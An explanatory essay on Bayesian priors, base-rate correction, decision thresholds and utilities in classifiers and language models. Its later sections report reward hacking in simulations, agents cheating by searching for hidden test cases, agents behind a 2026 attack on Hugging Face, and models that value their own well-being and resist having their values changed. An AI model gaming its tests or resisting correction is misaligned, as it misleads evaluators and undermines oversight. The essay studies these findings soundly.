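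Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, inferred small models' priors by asking questions that contain no evidence. They gave the models random letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted the alphabet, so no shift from 0 to 25 was better supported than another. They then read the probability each model gave to each possible answer, instead of forcing a choice. One Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, while a Llama model spread its probability more widely. The researchers treat these priors as summaries of behaviour, not as something stored inside the models.

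They also applied the method to questions about social groups where the correct answer is "unknown". On a standard measure of bias, Gemma 3 4B scored similarly for disability and religion. For disability, it rarely answered "unknown" and guessed both for and against the stereotype. For religion, it usually answered "unknown", but when it did guess, it leaned toward the stereotype.

Some statisticians ask a language model to write a prior for them. Riegler and Hellton (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, found that the models' priors could get the direction of associations right but were often too confident. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested such priors in regressions with few data points. On 18 additional problems, the suggested values helped on six and hurt on four. Claude Opus 4.7, like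 Yang's agents, responded to names. When Zou and Liu hid the variable names, it returned the same uninformative prior every time, so any benefit came from its background knowledge of them.

Asking an AI model the same question again does not provide an independent opinion. Zou and Liu found that the errors in different answers were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, even when the question was reworded or put to models from different companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. A statistician who treats the answers as independent will therefore calculate too small an uncertainty, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

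A language model might also state one prior and use another. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes how to check this for simple predictive models by estimating the parameters that best reproduce the language model's predictions, then comparing them with the prior it stated. Yang's study has a similar limitation, because choosing between two short claims is a very different task from analysing a dataset.

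### Agents with assigned beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs and recorded how these affected their analyses. One question, which 42 human research teams had already studied with the same survey data, was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short persona instructing it to favour or oppose immigration, but also to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 specifications in ten rounds and chose one to report.

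Human researchers with opposing views had differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how welfare support changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. The agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. They still differed by 0.8 points after the immigration data were randomly shuffled to remove any real relationship.

The two groups started with nearly identical results, but their results diverged over the ten rounds. Specifications based on the number of new arrivals tended to give positive effects, while those based on the total number of immigrants tended to give negative ones. Agents in favour of immigration used the specifications based on new arrivals more. The agents' choice of what to report then widened the gap.

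These differences were hard to detect from the reports. Another AI system reviewed 160 analyses across four research questions and passed 86% of them. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and for 78% of these, most of the panel found no major error. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a system that maps the choices agents make in their analyses. The system extracts these choices from both the agents' code and their written accounts, and a case study found measurable gaps between the two.

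Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have done. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that passed review, and t is the reported result, then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

A low m-value might indicate selective reporting. Of the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if analyses were chosen at random. But an unusual analysis can be correct. For example, if most agents chose the misleading specification in Yang's vaccine data, the correct result could look extreme. A second AI model produced similar m-values, which is reassuring, but both models could share a bias.

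### When the user has the wrong prior

The prior of the person using an AI system can also cause harm, even if the system's prediction is accurate. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, simulated a doctor who uses a machine-learning model to choose a chemotherapy dose. The doctor is perfectly rational and updates by Bayes' rule, but doesn't know exactly how past patients were treated.

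In the simulation, a patient with body weight X who receives dose A survives for an average of

12 − 0.1X + A months

so each unit of the dose adds a month. The model learns to predict survival from the weights of 1,000 past patients, without using their doses. The doctor sees a new patient's weight and the model's prediction, infers how well the treatment works, and chooses a dose of 20 over 10 only if the expected benefit exceeds five months. The real benefit is ten months, so 20 is the right choice.

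Under the simulation's equations, the prediction can mislead the doctor. Past patients with a weight of 80 received an average dose of 12, so the model predicts 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months. Suppose the doctor starts with the right belief about the treatment's effect but wrongly thinks the average past dose was 30. To explain the prediction, the doctor concludes that each unit adds only about 0.4 months. The expected benefit of the higher dose drops to four months, so the doctor gives the lower one. The patient can then expect 14 months, instead of 24 if the doctor had never seen the prediction.

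The same prediction can help a doctor who has the right belief about past doses. A doctor who initially thought each unit added only 0.3 months would choose the lower dose without the model. After seeing the prediction of 16 months, they would correct their estimate to about one month per unit and choose the higher dose.

Nyberg and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each setting of the doctor's prior and found both effects. In this example, the decision changes only once the doctor's estimate of the average past dose reaches about twice the true figure. When the prediction model was misspecified because it lacked a constant term, even a moderate error about past patients' weights could cause harm. The simulations cover only simple linear relationships and a single prediction, and real doctors may not reason like the simulated one.

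A more accurate prediction model would not solve the problem. In a second example, the average outcome equals a patient characteristic plus the treatment level times its effect. If past treatment averaged 1 and its effect is 1, the model correctly predicts an outcome of 2 for a patient whose characteristic is 1. It would also predict 2 if past treatment had averaged −1, measured from some baseline, and its effect were −1. A user who wrongly assumes the second case concludes that treatment is harmful and withholds it, which lowers the expected outcome from 2 to 1. If the model's developers disclose the true average treatment level, the user infers the right effect and treats the patient.

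## How do a wrong base rate and wrong costs change a decision?

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier that gives a patient a 90% probability of having a disease. The classifier was calibrated in its developers' tests, which means that 90% of the patients given this probability had the disease. But the base rate, which is how common the disease is in a population, was 50% in those tests and is only 1% at the clinic. The right probability for this patient is therefore much lower than 90%.

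Bayes' rule gives the correction. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the patient's test results if the patient is ill, divided by their probability if the patient is healthy. The prior odds come from the base rate. If the likelihood ratio is the same in both populations, we only need to replace the old prior odds with the new ones:

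new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Here the old posterior odds are 9, the old prior odds are 1 and the new prior odds are 1/99. So the new posterior odds are 1/11, which is a probability of about 0.083.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have these test results. Of 10,000 patients at the clinic, 100 are ill and 9,900 are healthy. Then 90 ill patients and 990 healthy ones have the results, so 90 of the 1,080 patients with these results are ill.

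Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula and points out that it lets us use a classifier on a population different from the one it was trained on. If developers don't know the eventual base rate, he considers it reasonable to train on equal numbers of each class and correct for the base rate later.

The correction assumes that ill patients have the same mix of test results at the clinic as in the developers' data, and that healthy patients do too. This assumption can easily be wrong, for example if the clinic sees milder cases. Perhaps only 45% of its ill patients have these results. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5 instead of 9, and the right probability is 1 in 23, or about 4%.

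The correction is also wrong when the base rate differs only because a cause of the disease is more or less common. Suppose a classifier predicts lung disease from whether a person smokes. The disease is rarer in a town with few smokers, but if each smoker's risk is the same as elsewhere, the old probability is still right and correcting it would make it wrong. No correction can give any probability to a disease that the classifier's model class leaves out, because that disease's prior odds are zero.

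### The cost of each mistake

Even the right probability doesn't determine what to do. Let F be the extra cost of treating a healthy patient, compared with leaving that patient alone, and let M be the extra cost of failing to treat an ill one. If the probability of illness is p, treating is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when p exceeds

p* = F / (F + M)

Elkan derives this threshold for two classes. In the four-agent example, F = L and M = 1, so the threshold is L/(1 + L).

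The assembly-line program that maximised correct guesses in effect used a threshold of 1/2, which is right only if F and M are equal. Picking the most likely of several classes likewise assumes that all errors cost the same. If every error costs c and correct answers cost nothing, choosing a class whose probability is q has an expected cost of c(1 − q), which is lowest for the most likely class.

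The threshold can vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a credit-card payment of x dollars. Refusing is worth 20 dollars if the payment is fraudulent, but −20 dollars if it is legitimate because refusal annoys the customer. Approving loses x dollars if the payment is fraudulent and earns 0.02x dollars if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a 10-dollar payment when the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a 1,000-dollar payment when it is above 4%.

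Elkan warns that people often measure these costs from inconsistent starting points. A widely used set of German loan data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer is. The 1 is a missed profit, so lending to a good customer should count as a gain of 1 and refusing anyone as 0. Both versions give the same threshold for refusing, a 1 in 6 chance of default, but they give different totals. Suppose we compare four good loans with a group of one good loan, one bad loan, one good customer refused and one bad customer refused. The four good loans are worth 8 more under the corrected values, but only 6 more under the published costs.

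Engineers often try to build unequal costs into a classifier by changing the class proportions in the training data. Under the base-rate formula, they can make a cut-off of 0.5 act like a threshold of p* by multiplying the number of negative examples by p*/(1 − p*), which is 9 for a threshold of 90%. Elkan advises against doing this with standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods because he finds that it has little effect on the resulting classifiers. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

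### Choosing among three treatments

A doctor often has more options than there are possible diagnoses. *Decisions* (2025), another chapter of Porta Mana and Mæland's notes, gives an example with three treatments. The table shows how many years of life a patient loses under each treatment. The last column is the expected loss when the probability of illness is p.

| Treatment | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy | Expected loss (years) |
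|---|---|---|---|
| A (mild) | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| B (intermediate) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (intensive) | 0 | 4 | 4(1 − p) |

Treatment A is best when p is below 25%, C is best when it is above 75%, and B is best in between.

Suppose the doctor treating the patient from the start of this section uses the wrong base rate and believes the uncorrected 90%. The doctor chooses C and expects a loss of 0.4 years. With the correct probability of 1 in 12, C has an expected loss of 3.67 years, while A has one of only 0.33. The wrong base rate therefore makes the patient lose an extra three years and four months on average, although the doctor applied the utilities correctly.

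The doctor doesn't need to know the base rate exactly. With a likelihood ratio of 9, treatment A is best for any base rate below about 3.6%, B from there to 25%, and C above that. A doctor who thought the base rate was 3% instead of 1% would still correctly choose A.

If a classifier only answers "yes" or "no", the doctor cannot tell from a "yes" whether B or C is better, even if "yes" reliably means that the probability of illness is above 50%. *Decisions* also describes a patient who is equally likely to come from a group in which 10% are ill or one in which 90% are. The probability of illness is then 50%, so the doctor should choose B, even though B is not the best treatment for either group.

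### Scores that are not probabilities

So far the classifier has been calibrated, but many are not. The score from a random forest, a collection of decision trees, is the fraction of trees that vote for a class. A neural network usually ends with a softmax function, which turns its outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers look like probabilities, but neither calculation makes them match how often the class occurs.

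In *Don't guess what's true*, Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) measured how a classifier's scores differed from the actual probabilities in a drug-discovery problem, predicting whether a molecule is active against a particular protein. When their random forest gave a score of 0.5, the probability that the molecule was active was about 75%. At a score of 1, it was only 92%. A doctor who read similarly miscalibrated scores as probabilities would give treatment B at a score of 0.6, when C would be better.

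Correcting such a score for the base rate can make it worse. Only 9% of the molecules were active, but the researchers had duplicated active ones in the training data until the two classes were equal. Someone who trusted the score of 0.5 and corrected it from a base rate of 50% to 9% would get 9%, which is much further from 75% than the original score.

Dyrland and colleagues propose a "probability transducer", which treats the classifier's output like the result of a medical test. They run the trained classifier on held-out molecules whose classes they know, then use Bayesian methods to estimate how scores and classes occur together. This gives the probability of each class for any future score. They can't use the training molecules because the classifier has already adjusted to their labels. The method assumes that the curve relating scores to probabilities is fairly smooth, but it doesn't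 assume a particular shape. The calculation took at most 75 minutes, and the classifier doesn't need to be changed.

The user then supplies utilities, and the program picks the option with the highest expected utility. The researchers compared this with the usual method of picking the class with the higher score, using four sets of utilities on 3,588 new molecules. The table lists the utilities in each set in this order: correct "inactive", missed active molecule, false alarm, correct "active". The other columns give the threshold for calling a molecule active and the average utility per molecule.

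| Utilities | Threshold | Forest, usual method | Forest, transducer | Network, usual method | Network, transducer | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 1 |
| 1, −10, 0, 10 | 4.8% | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.52 | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| 1, 0, −10, 10 | 52.4% | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.82 |
| 10, 0, −10, 1 | 95.2% | 8.95 | 9.09 | 8.63 | 9.09 | 9.18 |

The gains were small when the threshold was close to 50%, as expected. The largest gain came when missing an active molecule was a very serious error. In that case, the forest missed 7 active molecules instead of about 80, but gave 212 false alarms instead of 37. The choice of classifier also depended on the utilities. Under the usual method, the network did better than the forest in this case but worse in the other three.

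In the last row, the transducer labelled every molecule inactive. No score from either classifier justified a probability above 93%, which is below the 95.2% threshold. A user with these utilities would do better to ignore both classifiers.

Dyrland and colleagues also tested a change in the base rate. They kept all the active molecules and only half as many inactive ones, so two thirds were active. On a scale from 0, the worst possible score, to 1, the best, the forest's median score over many sets of utilities fell from 0.967 to 0.834. With the transducer and the new base rate, the median fell only from 0.974 to 0.967.

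This test favoured the correction, because removing molecules at random leaves the mix of scores within each class unchanged, and the researchers supplied the correct new base rate. The work is a draft and covers only one protein. Its main comparison is with a method that ignores the utilities, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires the transducer. The researchers also combined the raw scores directly with the utilities, which generally beat the usual method and sometimes beat the transducer, but was worse than the transducer on average.

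### Comparing classifiers for many users

A developer may not know the utilities of everyone who will use a classifier. Decision-curve analysis, which the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, evaluates it over a range of thresholds instead. A user whose threshold is p* is implicitly treating one false alarm as costing p*/(1 − p*) times what a correct detection gains. The net benefit of a classifier on n cases is therefore

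net benefit = (correct detections − false alarms × p*/(1 − p*)) / n

An analyst plots the net benefit at every plausible threshold and compares it with acting in every case and acting in none. Acting in none always has a net benefit of 0.

On such a curve for the drug-discovery results, a threshold of 4.8% means that a false alarm subtracts one twentieth of what a detection adds. The forest's net benefit per 1,000 molecules is then 68 under the usual method and 86 with the transducer, compared with 45 for calling every molecule active. At a threshold of 95.2%, a false alarm subtracts 20 times what a detection adds. The forest's net benefit under the usual method is then −138, so calling no molecules active is better.

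In cost-sensitive learning, researchers similarly compare the expected cost of classifiers over a range of possible costs (Drummond and Holte, 2005). With either approach, users can read the curve at the point that matches their own utilities, so they don't have to agree on a single set. But net benefit depends on how common the condition is in the test data, so a curve from a study where half the patients were ill can mislead a clinic where 1% are. The two-option formula also doesn't cover decisions with more options, such as a choice among three treatments.

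### When the population is uncertain

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS [out-of-sample] Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, argue that machine-learning researchers should stop relying on performance on held-out data. A good score on one test set is weak evidence of how an algorithm will perform on a population that differs from it. They recommend statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A researcher using it lists the populations that might have produced the training data and those on which the algorithm might have to work. For each possible pair of populations, one from each list, the researcher then calculates the algorithm's average performance over all the training samples it could have received.

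This usually leaves no algorithm that is best in every population, so the researcher also needs a rule for choosing one. Dominitz and Manski favour minimax regret. An algorithm's regret in a population is how much worse it does than the best algorithm for that population. Under minimax regret, the researcher picks the algorithm whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose the doctor in the treatment example knows only that the base rate is at most 5%. With a likelihood ratio of 9, the patient's probability of illness is between 0 and 32%. Treatment A's regret is largest at 32%, where A loses 1.29 years and B loses 1, a regret of 0.29. If the patient is certainly healthy, B has a regret of 1 and C has a regret of 4, so minimax regret selects A. A more cautious rule, which minimises the largest expected loss instead of the largest regret, selects B, because A could lose 1.29 years. A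 Bayesian would put a prior on the base rate and average over it.

Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that their approach often requires a lot of computation. The practical results they summarise measure accuracy by squared error or the proportion of wrong answers. Their argument about changing populations is convincing, but researchers still need practical methods for problems with unequal costs.

### Utilities that are hard to state

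Sayin, Yang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* that accuracy already assumes how bad an error is, although people often defend it because it is easy to calculate and nobody knows exactly how bad an error is. They study classifiers that can pass a case to a human when their confidence is low. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, passing the case on is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −k. If k is 0, the classifier should answer every case, and its average value is its accuracy. Ranking these classifiers by accuracy therefore assumes that a wrong answer is no worse than asking for help. The researchers report that this can lead people to choose models that do more harm than good, and that simple older models can beat complex ones that are poorly calibrated.

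This reply shows that anyone who leaves out the utilities is still choosing them, but it doesn't make them easier to choose. People with the same prognosis can reasonably want different things. If a patient considers the side effects of treatment B as bad as losing 1.5 years of life, A is better up to a probability of 37.5%. At a probability of 30%, this patient should choose A, while someone who agrees with the table should choose B. One classifier can serve both patients, but only if its developers keep the utilities out of the training loss. Dyrland and colleagues object to building them in because any change in the utilities would require retraining.

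Keeping utilities separate from probabilities helps less when an institution must divide a limited service among many people. The institution then needs a single ranking, and someone has to decide whose interests count and how much.

### When cost stood in for medical need

The choice of what to predict can also give a model the wrong utility, as a reward function can for a language model. For example, American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to find patients for a programme of extra care. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type assessed about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's predictions for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

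The programme was for patients with complex medical needs, but the algorithm predicted what their care would cost. Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average than white patients but cost only 12% more. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

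Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM, an American health-research foundation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved the problem, because actual costs differed between equally sick patients. Cost could have been the right thing for an insurer to predict when planning its budget, but it was the wrong one for a hospital that wanted to help the sickest patients.

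The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. This version reduced the bias by 84% according to the news site HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. Bias here means the number of extra chronic illnesses among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score. The reduction is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, but it doesn't show how much patients' health improved or whether hospitals adopted the new version.

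The aim was to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. But some very ill patients may gain little from the programme, so even a perfect measure of need would not be quite the right target. Finding out which patients benefit would require evidence about the programme's effects.

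The researchers offered to help other organisations remove similar biases for free, and later work has looked for ways to detect them earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents a method called AEquity and reports that it could identify the least biased label from the records of only 1,024 patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the original algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is easy to measure reliably.

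Giving an algorithm more information can make this kind of error worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this for systems that predict arrests as a substitute for crimes. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. Someone with two past arrests has then probably committed four offences if they live in the first neighbourhood and eight if they live in the second. If each person's future number of offences is halfway between their past number and an average of six, the first will commit five and the second seven, which lead to 2.5 and 1.75 arrests on average. An algorithm that uses the neighbourhood will predict arrests better, but it will rank the person who commits fewer offences as the greater risk.

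Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, leaving out a piece of information improves predictions of the true outcome if, given everything else the algorithm uses, that information is related to the true outcome and to the substitute in opposite directions. But developers can usually measure only the relationship with the substitute, so they have to make assumptions about the true outcome to decide what to leave out.

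## What utilities does training give to language models and agents?

The hospital algorithm had a single training target, the cost of care. Developers usually train a language model in several stages, each with a different objective that gives weight to some outcomes and none to others.

### Three training objectives

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The loss is again −log q, where q is now the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the model does best when its probabilities match the text, whether or not the text is true. If 30% of sentences with a certain beginning end in a popular myth, the ideal prediction gives the myth a probability of 30%. The loss also doesn't depend on how much an error matters. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 10%, the loss is 3.3 bits,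 whether the digit belongs to a drug dose or a football score.

Many developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give answers with a high predicted reward. This objective rewards whatever people favour when they compare answers, so it doesn't penalise errors they don't notice.

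*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a reward as

reward = αT + (1 − α)S

where T is the probability that an answer is truly acceptable, and S is a feature that people rewarded although it doesn't make an answer acceptable. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. A common form of this training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a smaller λ changes the model more.

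Suppose α is 0.6 and, before training, the model is equally likely to give a careful answer (T = 0.9, S = 0) or a flattering one (T = 0.5, S = 1). The reward is 0.54 for the careful answer and 0.70 for the flattering one. With λ = 0.1, training raises the probability of the flattering answer from 50% to 83%, which lowers the share of acceptable answers from 70% to 57%.

For mathematics and programming, a program can check the work and give a reward if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. This avoids the errors of human judges, but the reward leaves out everything the checker doesn't measure. For example, a sorting program that only stores the answers to its ten test cases gets the full reward.

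None of these objectives necessarily becomes the model's own goal. Training uses the reward to change the weights, and different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. For example, models that favoured correct code, passing tests or their users' approval would all earn the same reward as long as they wrote the same code. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also warn against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values.

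### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces such errors and that the usual way of grading models makes them persist.

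Their argument about pretraining turns a language model into a classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They then test the classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If V is the number of valid statements, they prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

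The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

For example, suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 possible errors, and 1/365 is below 1/364, so the classifier calls every date an error and is wrong about the valid half of the mixture. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often the model will state a wrong date.

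Facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, are especially hard to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. They disagree with several earlier writers that hallucination is inevitable, because a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly.

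Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for doing so. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, the model faces the same choice as the four agents in the opening section, with k in place of L. Answering therefore has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above k/(1 + k). When k is 0, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, k must be t/(1 − t).

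Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions. For the other 40, the first outputs "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 4 right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −260 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

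They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give "I don't know" partial credit, but perhaps less than it gives a fair answer containing a hallucination. This is good evidence that these benchmarks reward guessing. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination they cause, because a benchmark score is not a training reward and the team did not train models under different penalties. They also cite studies in which training on human preferences reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories.

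Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a model with a search engine for guessing whenever the search fails. They propose adding the penalty for errors and the confidence threshold to the instructions of existing benchmarks. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. Stating the threshold lets one model do well at every threshold; otherwise, the best model for a cautious user will differ from the best one for a user who doesn't mind errors. The proposal still treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad.

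### What a reward leaves out

Designers can correct a single missing penalty once they notice it, but some omissions are unavoidable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to legal contracts, which leave things out because a complete contract would be practically impossible or too costly to write. It advises AI researchers to expect rewards to be incomplete too, and to design for that.

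*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a powerful system optimises an incomplete reward. In the paper's model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together. A robot's reward depends on only some of these attributes, and the robot increases that reward as far as the resources allow.

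Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, and reaches 20 if all four equal 5. But the reward is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. Utility is then only 14.1, less than at the start.

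The main theorem gives two conditions under which utility eventually falls below any level we choose. The first is that, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the reward can fall far enough. The result then holds for any continuous reward that increases with every attribute it includes, and for any method of optimisation.

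A simpler case illustrates the first condition. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for x and can raise x only by lowering y by the same amount. If utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, it falls from −2 when x and y are both 0 to about −148 when x is 5 and y is −5, because each further increase in x adds less utility and each further decrease in y removes more. If utility were simply x + y, the exchange would never change utility, and the theorem would not apply.

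Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep all the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitable reward is a real gain, but this is hard to arrange for a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is for people to keep updating the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves utility at first, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

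### Experiments on reward hacking

The theorem concerns a robot that never stops optimising, so it leaves open how much harm a more limited system would do. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this by giving agents of different abilities the same faulty rewards. They tested nine faulty rewards across four simulations (road traffic, COVID policy, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid) and compared each with a "true" reward that the agents never received. Some of the faulty rewards gave the right quantities the wrong weights, and others replaced a quantity with a substitute or measured it in only part of the simulation.

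For five of the nine, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, because agents above a certain size switched strategies. In the traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars join the highway, while larger ones stopped them on the slip road, which kept the highway traffic from slowing down. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one wants to join. If joining slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the tenth car stops and the others travel at 30, the average is 27, even though the tenth car never arrives.

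Exploiting a faulty reward in this way is called reward hacking. It happened even though the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most simulations, so a designer could not rule it out by checking that the two usually rise together. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic methods for detecting the bad strategies. Each method did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

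The results also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the "faulty" reward was the patient's health and the "true" one was the total cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the health risk more, but used so much insulin that the cost rose. A wealthier patient might have preferred the larger networks' treatment. In Riverraid, the faulty reward did no harm, since larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored more points.

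Recent language-model agents also exploit their tests. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) summarises a report by METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, such as searching for hidden test cases. The figure covers difficult test tasks, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

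The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to be driven mainly by understanding how their test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This is consistent with training having rewarded them for high scores however they got them, but doesn't prove it. One question for root cause investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, is whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

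### Do language models have utilities of their own?

Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure a language model's preferences directly. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

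P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted a single set of utilities better. Larger models were also less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models' utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the possible results, as decision theory requires. Different large models had similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data.

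Developers would probably not have chosen some of these preferences. To compare the utilities of different lives and goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N lives or other goods. If the curves for two countries both have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten lives in the country with the lower b have the same utility as one life in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also assigned a higher utility to its own well-being than to that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, but also to having their values changed. Further training could alter these utilities. After the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly's majority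 rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

Critics often say that such preferences shift with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent rather than inconsistent. They report that larger models were more consistent across variations of the same question. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites several studies in which models' judgments changed with the order of the options, the phrasing or the method of asking.

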